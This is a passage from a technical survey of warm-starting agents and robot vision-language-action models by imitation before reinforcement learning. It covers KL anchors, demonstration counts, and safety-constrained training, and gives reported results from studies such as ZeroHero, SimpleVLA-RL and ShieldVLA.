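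Reasoning can deteriorate while the success rate still looks good. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes agents whose reasoning turns into a template that would fit any input. The paper's test checks which of 64 inputs makes a given piece of reasoning most probable. This should usually be the input that produced the reasoning, but if the reasoning has become a template, the test picks the right input only about 1.6% of the time, which is chance. The more common check, which measures how varied the reasoning is for a single input, misses this failure because a model can keep rewording the same template.

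### Ways to anchor the policy

An anchor adds a term to the training loss that doesn't depend on the reward. The most common kind is a KL penalty, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy of the warm-started model. With $\pi_0$ for the frozen copy, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy in training and $\beta$ for the strength of the anchor, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \beta\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(a\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}\Big]$$

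For a language model, $a$ is the next token and $s$ is all the text before it. Suppose the warm-started model ends its reply after the command with probability 0.99, and otherwise repeats itself. If that probability falls to 0.95, the penalty at this token is 0.02. If it falls to 0.6, the penalty is 0.46. The reward may be the same in all three cases, in which case only the penalty pushes the model back toward 0.99.

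*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) shows how much the penalty can matter on a long task. It trained a model to play Minecraft from videos of people playing, fine-tuned it by imitation on a narrower set of early-game clips, and then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe, which takes a skilled person over 20 minutes. With the penalty, the agent made the pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes. Without it, progress stalled after 100,000 episodes, and the agent collected only the first few items in the sequence, probably because it lost later skills, such as making a wooden pickaxe, while it practised chopping logs.

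An older approach keeps the demonstrations themselves in the training data. Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, introduced it as demo augmented policy gradient (DAPG), for a simulated hand with 24 joints. With 25 demonstrations of hammering a nail, the cloned policy often picked up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. The demonstrations contain the swing, but a policy that uses them only as a starting point has lost that information by the time it has learned a reliable grip. DAPG therefore adds a cloning term to the policy gradient:

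$$g = \sum_{(s,a)\in\rho_\pi} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,A(s,a) \;+\; \sum_{(s,a)\in\rho_D} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\;\lambda_0\lambda_1^{k}\max_{\rho_\pi} A$$

The first sum runs over the policy's own attempts $\rho_\pi$ and the second over the demonstrations $\rho_D$. Each demonstrated action is weighted by a fraction of the largest advantage in the current batch. The fraction starts at $\lambda_0 = 0.1$ and is multiplied by $\lambda_1 = 0.95$ at every iteration $k$.

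With a sparse reward, DAPG reached 90% success in 30 to 55 iterations on all four of its tasks, while reinforcement learning without demonstrations never reached 90% on three of them. DAPG used both the initial cloning and the added term, so these results don't show how much each contributed.

The KL penalty acts on states that the policy currently reaches, while the cloning term acts on states from the demonstrations. Wołczyk and colleagues compared the penalty with a method similar to the cloning term, which keeps the policy close to the old model on states stored from the earlier training. The KL penalty worked best in NetHack, where the cloned agent's training had covered the whole game. The stored states worked best on a four-stage robot task of which the pretrained policy had learned only the last two stages. With them, the fine-tuned policy completed all four stages 80% of the time.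 The KL penalty failed completely on this task because it also held the policy to the old model's behaviour in the first two stages, which the old model had never learned. A warm-started household agent is closer to the NetHack case, since its demonstrations run from start to finish.

Supervised training can also alternate with reinforcement learning in separate phases. *Improving Vision-Language-Action Model with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for a robot model. Reinforcement learning first trains only the small part of the network that outputs actions. A supervised phase then trains the whole network on the expert data and the successes the robot has just collected.

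Instead of using separate phases, Shen and colleagues add a cloning loss on the policy's own stored successes at each training step, with a weight of 0.1, and favour problems that the policy now solves less often. This raised the score on the arithmetic puzzles from 31.8% to 58.6%. For the 8B model on mathematics, the unrecovered loss fell from 17.5 to 4.5 points. The attained gain also fell, from 28.2 to 22.1, but the final score was 6.9 points higher. Unlike a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the method protects skills that the policy picked up after the warm start.

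To preserve the output format more directly, *T²PO* (2026) subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward when a reply does not have exactly one opening and one closing tag for each field. This penalty needs no reference model, but it covers only what a program can check, so it does not protect the quality of the reasoning.

### ZeroHero: small models that learned everything from the expert

An agent with no pretraining can lose the most during reinforcement learning, because it learned everything about language and the task from the demonstrations. *ZeroHero* (Sorokin, Volovikova et al., 2026) trained such agents from random weights, with about 5, 10 and 50 million parameters. The smallest is about a seventieth of the size of GPT-2 medium. Each agent cloned successful episodes from a much larger language model and then trained with PPO.

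The experiments used three environments. In Crafter, a survival game with 22 possible achievements, the agent writes a reason before each action. In WebShop, it writes its own search queries. ALFWorld-Dialogue is a version of ALFWorld that leaves out part of the instruction, such as where to put the object or how many to fetch. The agent can ask up to eight questions, which another language model answers from a hidden list of facts.

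About 1,200 to 2,200 recorded decisions were enough for the agents to achieve their first successes in each environment. With that much data, they earned 3.1 to 3.5 achievements in Crafter and completed 0.8% to 3.4% of WebShop tasks and 3.7% to 9.7% of ALFWorld-Dialogue tasks. Micheli and Fleuret's pretrained GPT-2 did far better on ALFWorld after perhaps 700 decisions, but it was given complete instructions.

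On ALFWorld-Dialogue, the 10M model's score rose unevenly with more demonstrations, from 5.2% with the smallest set to 7.5% with 8,020 decisions and 67.2% with all 63,379. With the full set, it beat both the smaller 5M model (51.5%) and the larger 50M model (41.0%).

Sorokin and colleagues started reinforcement learning from models that had cloned between a quarter and about half of the full sets. They ran plain PPO and a version with two additions. The first was a KL penalty towards the frozen cloned model, applied only to selected tokens. The second was a periodic supervised phase on the expert's replies, during which another KL term kept the agent's current choice of actions in place. The table compares the two versions after equal amounts of practice. The Crafter and WebShop figures come from training episodes, and the ALFWorld-Dialogue figures from 60 validation tasks.

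| Environment | Model size | Plain PPO | PPO with anchor and supervised phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter (achievements out of 22) | 5M | 14.3 | 15.4 |
| WebShop (success) | 10M | 50.0% | 67.2% |
| ALFWorld-Dialogue (success) | 5M | 93.3% | 83.3% |

The anchored version did better in two environments and worse in the third. Both versions exceeded the expert's 12 achievements in Crafter, but neither reached the expert's 70% in WebShop.

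On 134 held-out ALFWorld-Dialogue tasks, the agent trained with PPO solved 74.4%, averaged over three runs, while the 26B expert model it had copied solved 67.9%, about nine fewer tasks. The agent solved 93.3% of the validation tasks, which suggests that those were easier for it. The validation scores are therefore better evidence of how the two versions rank than of how well either performs.

Sorokin and colleagues also gave 64 fixed Crafter prompts to three versions of the agent and looked for repetition. A correct reply has one "ACTION:" marker, followed by the command.

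| Agent | Practice steps | Replies with more than one marker | Repeated four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| After cloning | 0 | 0% | 0.6% |
| Plain PPO | 29.4 million | 71.9% | 19.9% |
| PPO with anchor and supervised phases | 15.9 million | 3.1% | 0.5% |

Plain PPO damaged the format in 46 of the 64 replies, compared with 2 for the anchored version. But the plain PPO agent had trained for almost twice as long, which may explain part of the difference. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the KL penalty from that of the supervised phases. Plain PPO still improved the agent's play, so the game program could evidently extract a usable action from many of the badly formatted replies, and the reward gave the agent no incentive to fix the format.

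That may help explain why the anchor was not needed in ALFWorld-Dialogue. The program there accepts a reply only if it has exactly one action marker, so a repeated marker wastes a turn and the reward already discourages it. The anchor there also covered different tokens, the commands and questions themselves, which tied the agent's decisions to a cloned model that solved only half of the validation tasks. Sorokin and colleagues did not test either explanation, and the 10-point gap is six tasks out of 60.

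A screen-reading version of the Crafter agent, with 12.6 million parameters, trained for much longer with the anchor and supervised phases. It earned 8.96 achievements after cloning, 18.48 after 50 million decisions and 19.19 after a billion. An anchor of this kind evidently doesn't stop an agent from improving far beyond its starting point, but there was no plain PPO run for comparison.

### An anchor on a robot model

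Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026) provide the cleanest comparison of anchoring methods in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*. They used a robot arm controlled by OpenVLA, a large model that takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs the arm's next movement as tokens. They trained only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the frozen model. Every run began from a version of OpenVLA already trained on a few demonstrations.

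The study first trained an adapter by cloning 2,000 demonstrations. It then compared four versions of PPO: plain PPO with a new adapter, PPO continued from the cloned adapter, PPO with a new adapter and a KL penalty towards the cloned policy, and PPO with a new adapter and a cloning loss on the demonstrations. The table gives success rates in percent in the training scene and in 15 scenes with altered action execution, wording or appearance.

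| Training | Training scene | Altered actions | Altered wording | Altered appearance | All altered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 82 | 46 | 60 | 74 | 62 |
| PPO, 1 million steps | 75 | 67 | 62 | 65 | 64 |
| PPO from the cloned adapter, 1 million steps | 87 | 51 | 69 | 78 | 69 |
| PPO with KL penalty, 1 million steps | 93 | 79 | 76 | 76 | 77 |
| PPO with cloning loss, 1 million steps | 91 | 74 | 73 | 74 | 74 |
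| PPO, 2 million steps | 92 | 82 | 75 | 76 | 77 |

PPO with the KL penalty matched plain PPO after half as much practice. Starting from the cloned adapter helped much less, and when the way actions were executed changed, the resulting policy was nearly as weak as one trained by cloning alone. Poyarkov and colleagues suggest that an adapter fitted closely to the demonstrations is harder for reinforcement learning to change.

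The guided runs didn't start from the cloned policy, so the penalty taught them its behaviour, whereas ZeroHero's anchor preserves behaviour the policy already has. The experiment shows that the same demonstrations can help more as guidance during reinforcement learning than as a starting point. It didn't test a policy that starts from the cloned adapter and also has an anchor. Each setting had only one or two training runs.

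### How tight should the anchor be, and for how long?

The trade-off has a simple form when the agent makes a single choice. Suppose training maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, this time measured from the policy to the warm-started model, which is the direction that Shen and colleagues discuss. The best policy is then

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

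where $r(a)$ is the expected reward of action $a$. Say that the cloned model goes to the right place 10% of the time, and that doing so raises the chance of success by 0.5. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy still goes there only 15% of the time. With $\beta = 0.2$ it goes there 58% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$, 94%. A tight anchor therefore holds the agent to the expert's mistakes.

For a choice that doesn't affect the reward, such as repeating a marker that the program ignores, the formula gives $\pi = \pi_0$ for any $\beta$ above zero, so even a loose anchor protects the format at the optimum. But training is noisy and never reaches the optimum, and a loose anchor may correct drift too slowly.

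In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, a strong penalty on divergence from the warm start kept the agent from improving its reward, while a weak one failed to protect its skills. Shen and colleagues found that a KL penalty reduced both gains and losses on mathematics. At high learning rates, it did not reliably prevent collapse, but replaying past successes did. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which trained a robot navigation policy, got better results after removing the penalty, though that policy was also protected by keeping most of its network frozen.

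An anchor can also do harm when the reward doesn't distinguish between attempts. Wang and colleagues found that updates from the reward shrank as the outcomes of attempts at a task became more alike, while updates from the regularisation terms, which included a KL penalty, stayed the same size. When every attempt in a group fails, only the regularisation moves the policy. They think this is one cause of template reasoning, and they got better results by training only on tasks with mixed outcomes.

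Most methods weight the anchor heavily at the start, when the policy is fragile, and reduce the weight later. DAPG multiplies the weight by 0.95 each iteration, which halves it about every 14 iterations, and the weight had fallen to 6–21% of its initial value by the time its tasks reached 90% success. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* started with a weight of 0.2 and halved it about every 1,400 iterations. *OGPO* (2026), a robot-control method, lowers a cloning weight linearly, typically from 1 to 0. *AMFT* (2025), a method for reasoning models, learns during training how to divide the weight between imitation and reward instead of following a fixed schedule.

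Few studies have directly tested relaxing the KL penalty during training. Poyarkov and colleagues held the KL weight at 0.6 for 100,000 steps and then reduced it to zero over the next 200,000. That run scored 93% in the training scene and 77% in the altered ones, while a constant weight of 0.6 gave 86% and 75%. Among the schedules that ended at zero, starting at 0.3 gave 82% and 63%, and starting at 0.1 gave 68% and 52%. The run that started at 0.1 did worse than plain PPO, which is hard to explain if a weaker penalty only gives less of the same benefit, and may reflect the small number of runs. The best weight could be higher than 0.6, the largest they tried.

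*ANCHOR* (2026) reports five runs per setting on simulated control tasks. Starting a cloning weight that fades during training at 10 instead of 1 made training much more stable on a kitchen task and on tasks where a hand turns a pen, but lowered the results in a large maze. On one pen task, a cloning weight fixed at 10 was more stable than the study's own method but ended with a lower success rate.

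These schedules come mainly from policies that output movements, which have no free text to drift. If a language agent's anchor faded to zero, only the reward would again keep its reasoning and format in place. ZeroHero's token mask suggests keeping the anchor on the reasoning and format while leaving the command free. Its Crafter agent, trained with a penalty on the language around the action, wrote tidy replies and still outperformed its expert, but no experiment has compared different masks in the same environment.

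## Does the approach carry over to models that output a robot's motor commands?

Most of the agents described so far act by writing text, which they already learned to do in pretraining. A vision-language-action (VLA) model, which is a language model extended to read images, instead turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Imitation followed by trial and error works for these models too, but they have more to learn in the imitation stage. Text contains no motor commands, so the model has to learn from demonstrations what its outputs mean.

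### From words to movements

Models that output motor commands usually produce the same seven numbers per step that the *EmbodyAgent* programs had to supply, as in *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025).

A language model can output a number if the number's range is divided into bins and each bin has its own token. Dividing the range from −1 to 1 into 256 bins makes each bin about 0.008 wide. *SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) used 256 action tokens and had the model output eight steps at a time on one benchmark, which makes 56 tokens per reply at seven numbers per step. Other models have a separate action module. A diffusion or flow module refines random noise into a movement over several passes, while a regression module computes the movement directly.

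The choice matters in the second stage, because PPO and GRPO need to know how probable each action was. Tokens come with probabilities, but a regression module gives the same answer every time, so it can't explore and has no probability to raise or lower. *Interactive Post-Training for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tan, Dou and colleagues, 2025) solves this by adding a small component that predicts how far the movement may vary around that answer. For a flow module, *Z-1* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to every refinement pass, so that the probability of each pass can be calculated. According to *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026), cloning trains a flow module on every stage of the refinement, while PPO trains it only on the few passes that the policy uses when it acts.

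Producing valid output is hardly an obstacle here, because if the program allows only the 256 action tokens, every reply is a movement the arm can attempt. But which token moves the hand two centimetres to the left depends on the robot and its controller, and a model can't learn that from text.

Developers usually train a vision-language-action (VLA) model on a large collection of robot recordings before anyone adapts it to a particular task. OpenVLA, which builds on the 7B Llama-2 model, was trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations. Even so, it performs poorly in unfamiliar settings. *SITCOM* (2025) reports success rates of 0%, 0% and 4.2% for OpenVLA on three tasks in a simulator it had not trained in. The researchers had to collect 100 demonstrations of their own.

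### Zero, 100 and 1,000 demonstrations

Li and colleagues tested how the number of cloned demonstrations affects reinforcement fine-tuning, an experiment that is missing for most household agents. They trained OpenVLA-OFT, a faster variant of OpenVLA, on five tasks in RoboTwin 2.0, a simulator of two-armed robots that varies the lighting, clutter, table height and wording of instructions. For each task, they cloned 0, 100 or 1,000 demonstrations, then ran the same reinforcement fine-tuning, a version of GRPO with a sparse reward.

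Without demonstrations, the model scored 0% on all five tasks both before and after reinforcement fine-tuning. Every attempt failed, so every group of attempts was uninformative. The table gives the success rates in percent for the other two starting points.

| Task | 100 demonstrations, cloning | Then GRPO | 1,000 demonstrations, cloning | Then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a can next to a pot | 9.4 | 51.6 | 28.1 | 61.2 |
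| Place object A to the left of B | 7.8 | 25.0 | 37.5 | 45.3 |
| Place object A to the right of B | 7.8 | 27.2 | 28.7 | 37.5 |
| Put a phone on a stand | 10.1 | 18.8 | 17.1 | 39.6 |
| Pick up two bottles | 1.2 | 4.3 | 29.7 | 68.3 |
| Average | 7.3 | 25.4 | 28.2 | 50.4 |

This is strong evidence that a VLA needs a warm start when the reward is sparse, since the runs differed only in the number of demonstrations. A VLA might still learn without a warm start if the reward gave partial credit, which Li and colleagues didn't try.

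They also conclude that reinforcement fine-tuning achieves almost nothing below some threshold of starting ability. The bottle task fits this, because at a success rate of 1.2% only about 9% of groups of eight attempts contain a success, compared with 94% at 29.7%. But the phone task started higher than either of the "place A" tasks and gained about half as much. The starting rate therefore doesn't fully predict the gain, and gains that shrink gradually as the starting rate falls would explain the table as well as a threshold does.

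On average, the policy that cloned 100 demonstrations and then had reinforcement fine-tuning (25.4%) did slightly worse than the one trained only by cloning 1,000 (28.2%). In this simulator, fine-tuning therefore helped slightly less on average than 900 extra demonstrations per task, though it helped far more on the can task and far less on the bottle task.

### How few demonstrations are enough?

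On LIBERO, an easier benchmark with one arm and less variation between scenes, a single demonstration of each task was enough. After cloning one demonstration per task, Li and colleagues' model succeeded 17.3% of the time on the ten long tasks, one of the benchmark's four main sets. Reinforcement fine-tuning raised this to 91.7%, above the 86.5% that the same model reached by cloning all 50 demonstrations per task.

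Tan and colleagues' method, RIPT-VLA, also uses a sparse reward and discards uninformative groups. It subtracts the average reward of the other attempts in the group from each reward, and doesn't divide by the standard deviation as GRPO does. With two successes in eight attempts, each success gets an advantage of $1 - 1/7 = 0.86$ and each failure gets $0 - 2/7 = -0.29$. A lone success gets 1.0. GRPO would give each success 1.73 in the first case and 2.65 in the second, so RIPT-VLA gives less extra weight to a rare success.

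Their best-known result is a rise in success rate from 3.5% to 97.2% with one demonstration. The model was QueST, a small VLA with 20 million parameters. It first trained on 50 demonstrations of the same task in another scene, such as putting a frying pan on a stove in a differently arranged kitchen. It then cloned one demonstration from the new scene and practised there for 15 rounds of at least 160 attempts, or at least 2,400 in total. The model had therefore seen 51 demonstrations of the task, and the result comes from the best of five pairs of scenes.

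Changing the goal was harder than changing the scene. In one example, the model learned to put a red mug on the right-hand plate and then had to put it on the left-hand one. After three demonstrations of the new goal, the cloned models averaged 0.7% success across five such pairs, and reinforcement fine-tuning raised this to 59.7%. With ten demonstrations, success rose from 29.4% to 79.7%. The movements are nearly the same in both tasks, so the few new demonstrations mainly have to connect a new instruction to skills the model already has.

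Practice also needs starting positions, which Tan and colleagues took from the demonstrations. They then found that adding more starting positions improved the policy that had cloned a single demonstration. A new starting position requires no recorded actions, so adding one takes almost no effort in a simulator, but on a physical robot someone has to set it up.

Cao and colleagues' Z-1 starts from a stronger model, π0.5, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. They first trained it to imitate 1,199 public demonstrations of 24 kitchen tasks in the RoboCasa simulator, about 50 per task, then ran GRPO separately on each task that seemed likely to benefit.

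The table compares the three systems. Success rates are in percent.

| Study | Test | Demonstrations per task | After cloning | After reinforcement fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, QueST | LIBERO, long tasks | 5 | 50.2 | 71.4 |
| Tan and colleagues, QueST | LIBERO, four sets | 50 | 82.7 | 93.6 |
| Tan and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT | LIBERO, four sets | 50 | 96.7 | 97.5 |
| Li and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT | LIBERO, four sets | 1 | 48.9 | 96.9 |
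| Li and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT | LIBERO, four sets | 50 | 91.0 | 99.1 |
| Li and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT | RoboTwin 2.0, 12 tasks | 1,000 | 38.3 | 68.8 |
| Cao and colleagues, Z-1 | RoboCasa, 24 tasks | About 50 | 67.4 | 80.6 |

The two OpenVLA-OFT models start from different scores because Li and colleagues rebuilt theirs to output tokens and use a single camera.

Z-1's gains averaged 13.2 points but varied widely across tasks. Success at turning on the sink tap rose from 29.2% to 98.4%, which accounts for almost 3 of the 13.2 points. Success at placing a mug in the coffee machine stayed at 37.5%. Eight of the 24 tasks have identical scores before and after, and Cao and colleagues seem to have kept the cloned policy for at least some of them. The other 16 tasks gained about 20 points on average.

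The tap task shows why credit assignment matters for motor commands. In each attempt, the arm first reaches the sink, and then a short phase of contact decides the outcome. If eight attempts approach the sink differently, GRPO can't separate the effect of the approach from the effect of the grip. Z-1 therefore lets one attempt make the approach, copies the simulator's state at that point, and starts the other attempts from the copy. This worked better than plain GRPO on the tap. On the stove task, practice helped little until Cao and colleagues also trained the part of the model that processes images and language, which suggests that the cloned policy was failing to locate the knob.

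Neither Li and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues used an anchor, whereas Poyarkov and colleagues found that one halved the practice their VLA needed.

### Leaving the demonstrations behind

In every RoboTwin demonstration of moving a can to a pot, the robot grasps the can, carries it and puts it down. After reinforcement fine-tuning, Li and colleagues' policy pushed the can into place instead. Both methods earn a reward of 1, so nothing in training favours the demonstrated one. This efficient shortcut shows that the second stage doesn't only refine the cloned behaviour. Any care implicit in the demonstrations can also disappear if the reward doesn't measure it. Pushing might be a bad idea if the can were open, for example.

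Li and colleagues also compared practice with further cloning, starting both from the model that had cloned one demonstration per task. They held out one task in each set of ten and either cloned 450 demonstrations of the other nine or practised on them. Further cloning often reduced success on the held-out task to 0%, while practice usually raised it, in one case from 43.3% to 71.8%. They call the held-out tasks unseen, but the starting model had probably cloned one demonstration of each. If so, the experiment mainly measures forgetting, and it suggests that heavy cloning on a narrow set of tasks can make a model forget more than reinforcement fine-tuning does.

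### What changes on a physical robot

In a simulator, a failed attempt takes a few seconds of computation. On a real robot, it uses robot time, often requires a person to reset the scene, and sometimes breaks something. A policy with a 3.5% success rate needs about 29 attempts per success on average, while one with a 50% rate needs two. If each attempt takes 200 seconds, the first policy takes about 95 minutes per success and the second takes less than 7.

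Real robots also can't practically make as many attempts as is normal in simulation. At 200 seconds each, the more than 16,000 attempts that *EmbodyAgent* needed would take one arm about 38 days of continuous operation.

Two of the techniques above also become harder to use. Z-1's shared approach doesn't work with a real sink because nobody can copy the sink's exact state. Methods that compare a group of attempts assume that every attempt starts from the same position, but a person resetting a table will be a little off each time. This second problem seems manageable. When Tan and colleagues randomly shifted the objects' starting positions, performance held steady for shifts of up to 2.5 cm. Even with shifts of 17.5 cm, practice gave a much better policy than cloning alone.

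A policy can avoid practising on the real robot by practising in simulation first and then moving to the robot. Li and colleagues trained policies by cloning 1,000 simulated demonstrations per task, had them practise in simulation, and tested the result on two real arms with 50 trials for each of four tasks. Average success more than doubled, from 17.5% after cloning to 38.5% after practice, without any real demonstrations, though the robot still failed most of the time. Success at stacking bowls rose from 38% to 70%, but success at picking up a bottle, which falls over if the first grasp is slightly off, rose only from 0% to 14%.

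Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in $\pi^*_{0.6}$, trained on the robots themselves. Their team at Physical Intelligence worked on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes, tasks that involve cloth, liquids and several minutes of work. Training went as follows:

1. The model learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots, then cloned demonstrations of the target task.
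2. The robot attempted the task. People marked each attempt as a success or failure, and in some attempts an operator took control to correct a mistake.
3. A second network, the value function, learned to predict how many steps remained until success.
4. The policy trained again on all the data so far, with each action labelled as better or worse than a threshold.

The label comes from the value function. Every step has a reward of −1, so if the network predicts 300 steps remaining, and 50 steps later it predicts 200, the actions in between get an advantage of

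$$-50 + (-200) - (-300) = +50$$

If the robot drops the shirt and the prediction rises to 320, the advantage is −70. The training data then includes the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" before each action. During deployment, the prompt always contains the positive label, so the policy produces the kind of action that followed that label in training. The method doesn't require action probabilities, so it suits flow modules, and it can reuse old data, including failures. On the same laundry data, PPO and a method that weights actions by their advantage both did far worse, though PPO was at a disadvantage because it is designed for fresh attempts.

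The number of attempts was small by the standards of simulation. Folding T-shirts and shorts took two rounds of 300 attempts, without any human corrections. With a limit of 200 seconds per attempt, that is up to about 33 hours of robot time. Box assembly took two rounds of 960 attempts, 360 of them with an operator ready to step in. With a limit of 600 seconds per attempt, that is up to about 320 hours.

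Compared with cloning alone, practice roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest laundry and on espresso, and more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour. On the easier laundry task, success was already near its maximum after cloning, so practice mainly made the robot faster. In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the cloned policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

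The human corrections are a form of DAgger, with the operator as the expert. Amin and colleagues mark every corrected action as positive. They see corrections as a way to fix large mistakes and show the robot things it would not find by itself. They leave speed and fine detail to the robot's own practice, because an operator who takes over in the middle of a movement can't improve either very much.

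The method depends on its warm start more explicitly than most. Amin and colleagues describe the robot's exploration as largely greedy, meaning it tries only small variations on what it would do anyway. They consider this reasonable because the cloned policy already acts sensibly. To guard against drift without an anchor, they keep the demonstrations in the training data and, in every round, train the policy again from the pretrained model instead of continuing from its latest version. People still label the attempts and reset the scene, so the robot is far from learning unattended.

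### Safety limits, and imitation as a safeguard

It would be natural to hope that a robot that starts by copying careful people will also be a safe one. Borong Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, tested how much explicit safety training adds. They start from a policy trained by imitation and continue with reinforcement learning under a limit on unsafe events. The robot moves around a home and handles objects, and according to the project's web page the training takes place in simulation. The aim is to solve

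$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

where $r_t$ is the reward, $c_t$ is the cost of any safety violation at step $t$, and $d$ is the limit. In practice, the training maximises $r_t - \lambda c_t$ and raises the weight $\lambda$ whenever the average cost exceeds the limit.

SafeVLA reduced the cumulative cost of safety violations by 83.58% compared with the best previous method, and its task success was 3.85% higher. The result shows that a robot policy can be good at its task and still have many avoidable violations. But the comparison is with another trained method, not with the cloned policy that SafeVLA started from, so it doesn't measure how much safety the imitation stage provided.

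Imitation may provide only part of what these policies need. Demonstrators avoid accidents, so their recordings contain few near-collisions or recoveries from them. Cloning also trains the policy to match the expert's movements without considering the consequences of a mismatch, so a two-centimetre error counts the same in empty space as next to a glass. *Act on What You See*, a study of robots moving among people, found that pretrained vision-language-action models already represent the difference between a person and an object, and even signs of a coming collision, but that cloning fails to turn this information into suitable actions.

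SafeVLA's limit is also soft, because it applies to an average. Suppose that $d$ is 1 per attempt. Leaving discounting aside, a policy that does no harm in 99 attempts and causes damage worth 100 in the next one meets the limit exactly. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, object that a single collision can be irreversible. They replace the average with the worst moment:

$$V(s) = \max_\pi \min_{t \ge 0}\, \gamma^t\, \ell(s_t)$$

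Here $\ell$ is a safety margin, positive in a safe state and negative in a violation. If an attempt passes obstacles with margins of 5, 3, −1 and 4, its worst margin is −1, and the three positive margins don't offset it. $V(s)$ is negative when no policy could avoid a violation from state $s$.

A network learns to estimate this quantity. Based on the estimate, the policy trains only on task reward at steps where a safe continuation exists, and only on moving towards safety at all other steps. SafeVLA's penalty applies at every step, which can make a policy overly cautious even when nothing is at risk. Safety margins can't be read directly from camera images, so a separate vision-language model scores each image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is heading towards it.

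Averaged over five navigation and manipulation tests, ShieldVLA had 57% lower safety costs than SafeVLA and a success rate 0.13 higher. Its safety estimates are learned, so they can be wrong, and Tayal and Nambi present their safety results as measurements rather than guarantees. *VLSA* (2025) argues that training alone can't enforce a limit while the robot is running, and proposes a separate layer that checks movements against explicit constraints.

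A good warm start can make safety harder to learn. Tayal and Nambi note that a cloned policy rarely enters some kinds of dangerous states, so a fixed set of safety questions tends to miss them. They look for safe images that score as more dangerous than unsafe ones, then have a larger model write a new question to separate the two.

These safety figures describe finished policies. On hardware, violations during learning matter too, and *SafeDojo* (2026) lists unsafe exploration as a weakness of methods that learn safety limits by direct trial and error. It instead uses a learned video model to predict an action's safety cost before carrying it out. A cloned policy should have fewer accidents while learning than one that moves at random, but this protects less than a safety limit would, and the pushed can shows how easily a policy loses habits during reinforcement learning when the reward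 doesn't cover them.
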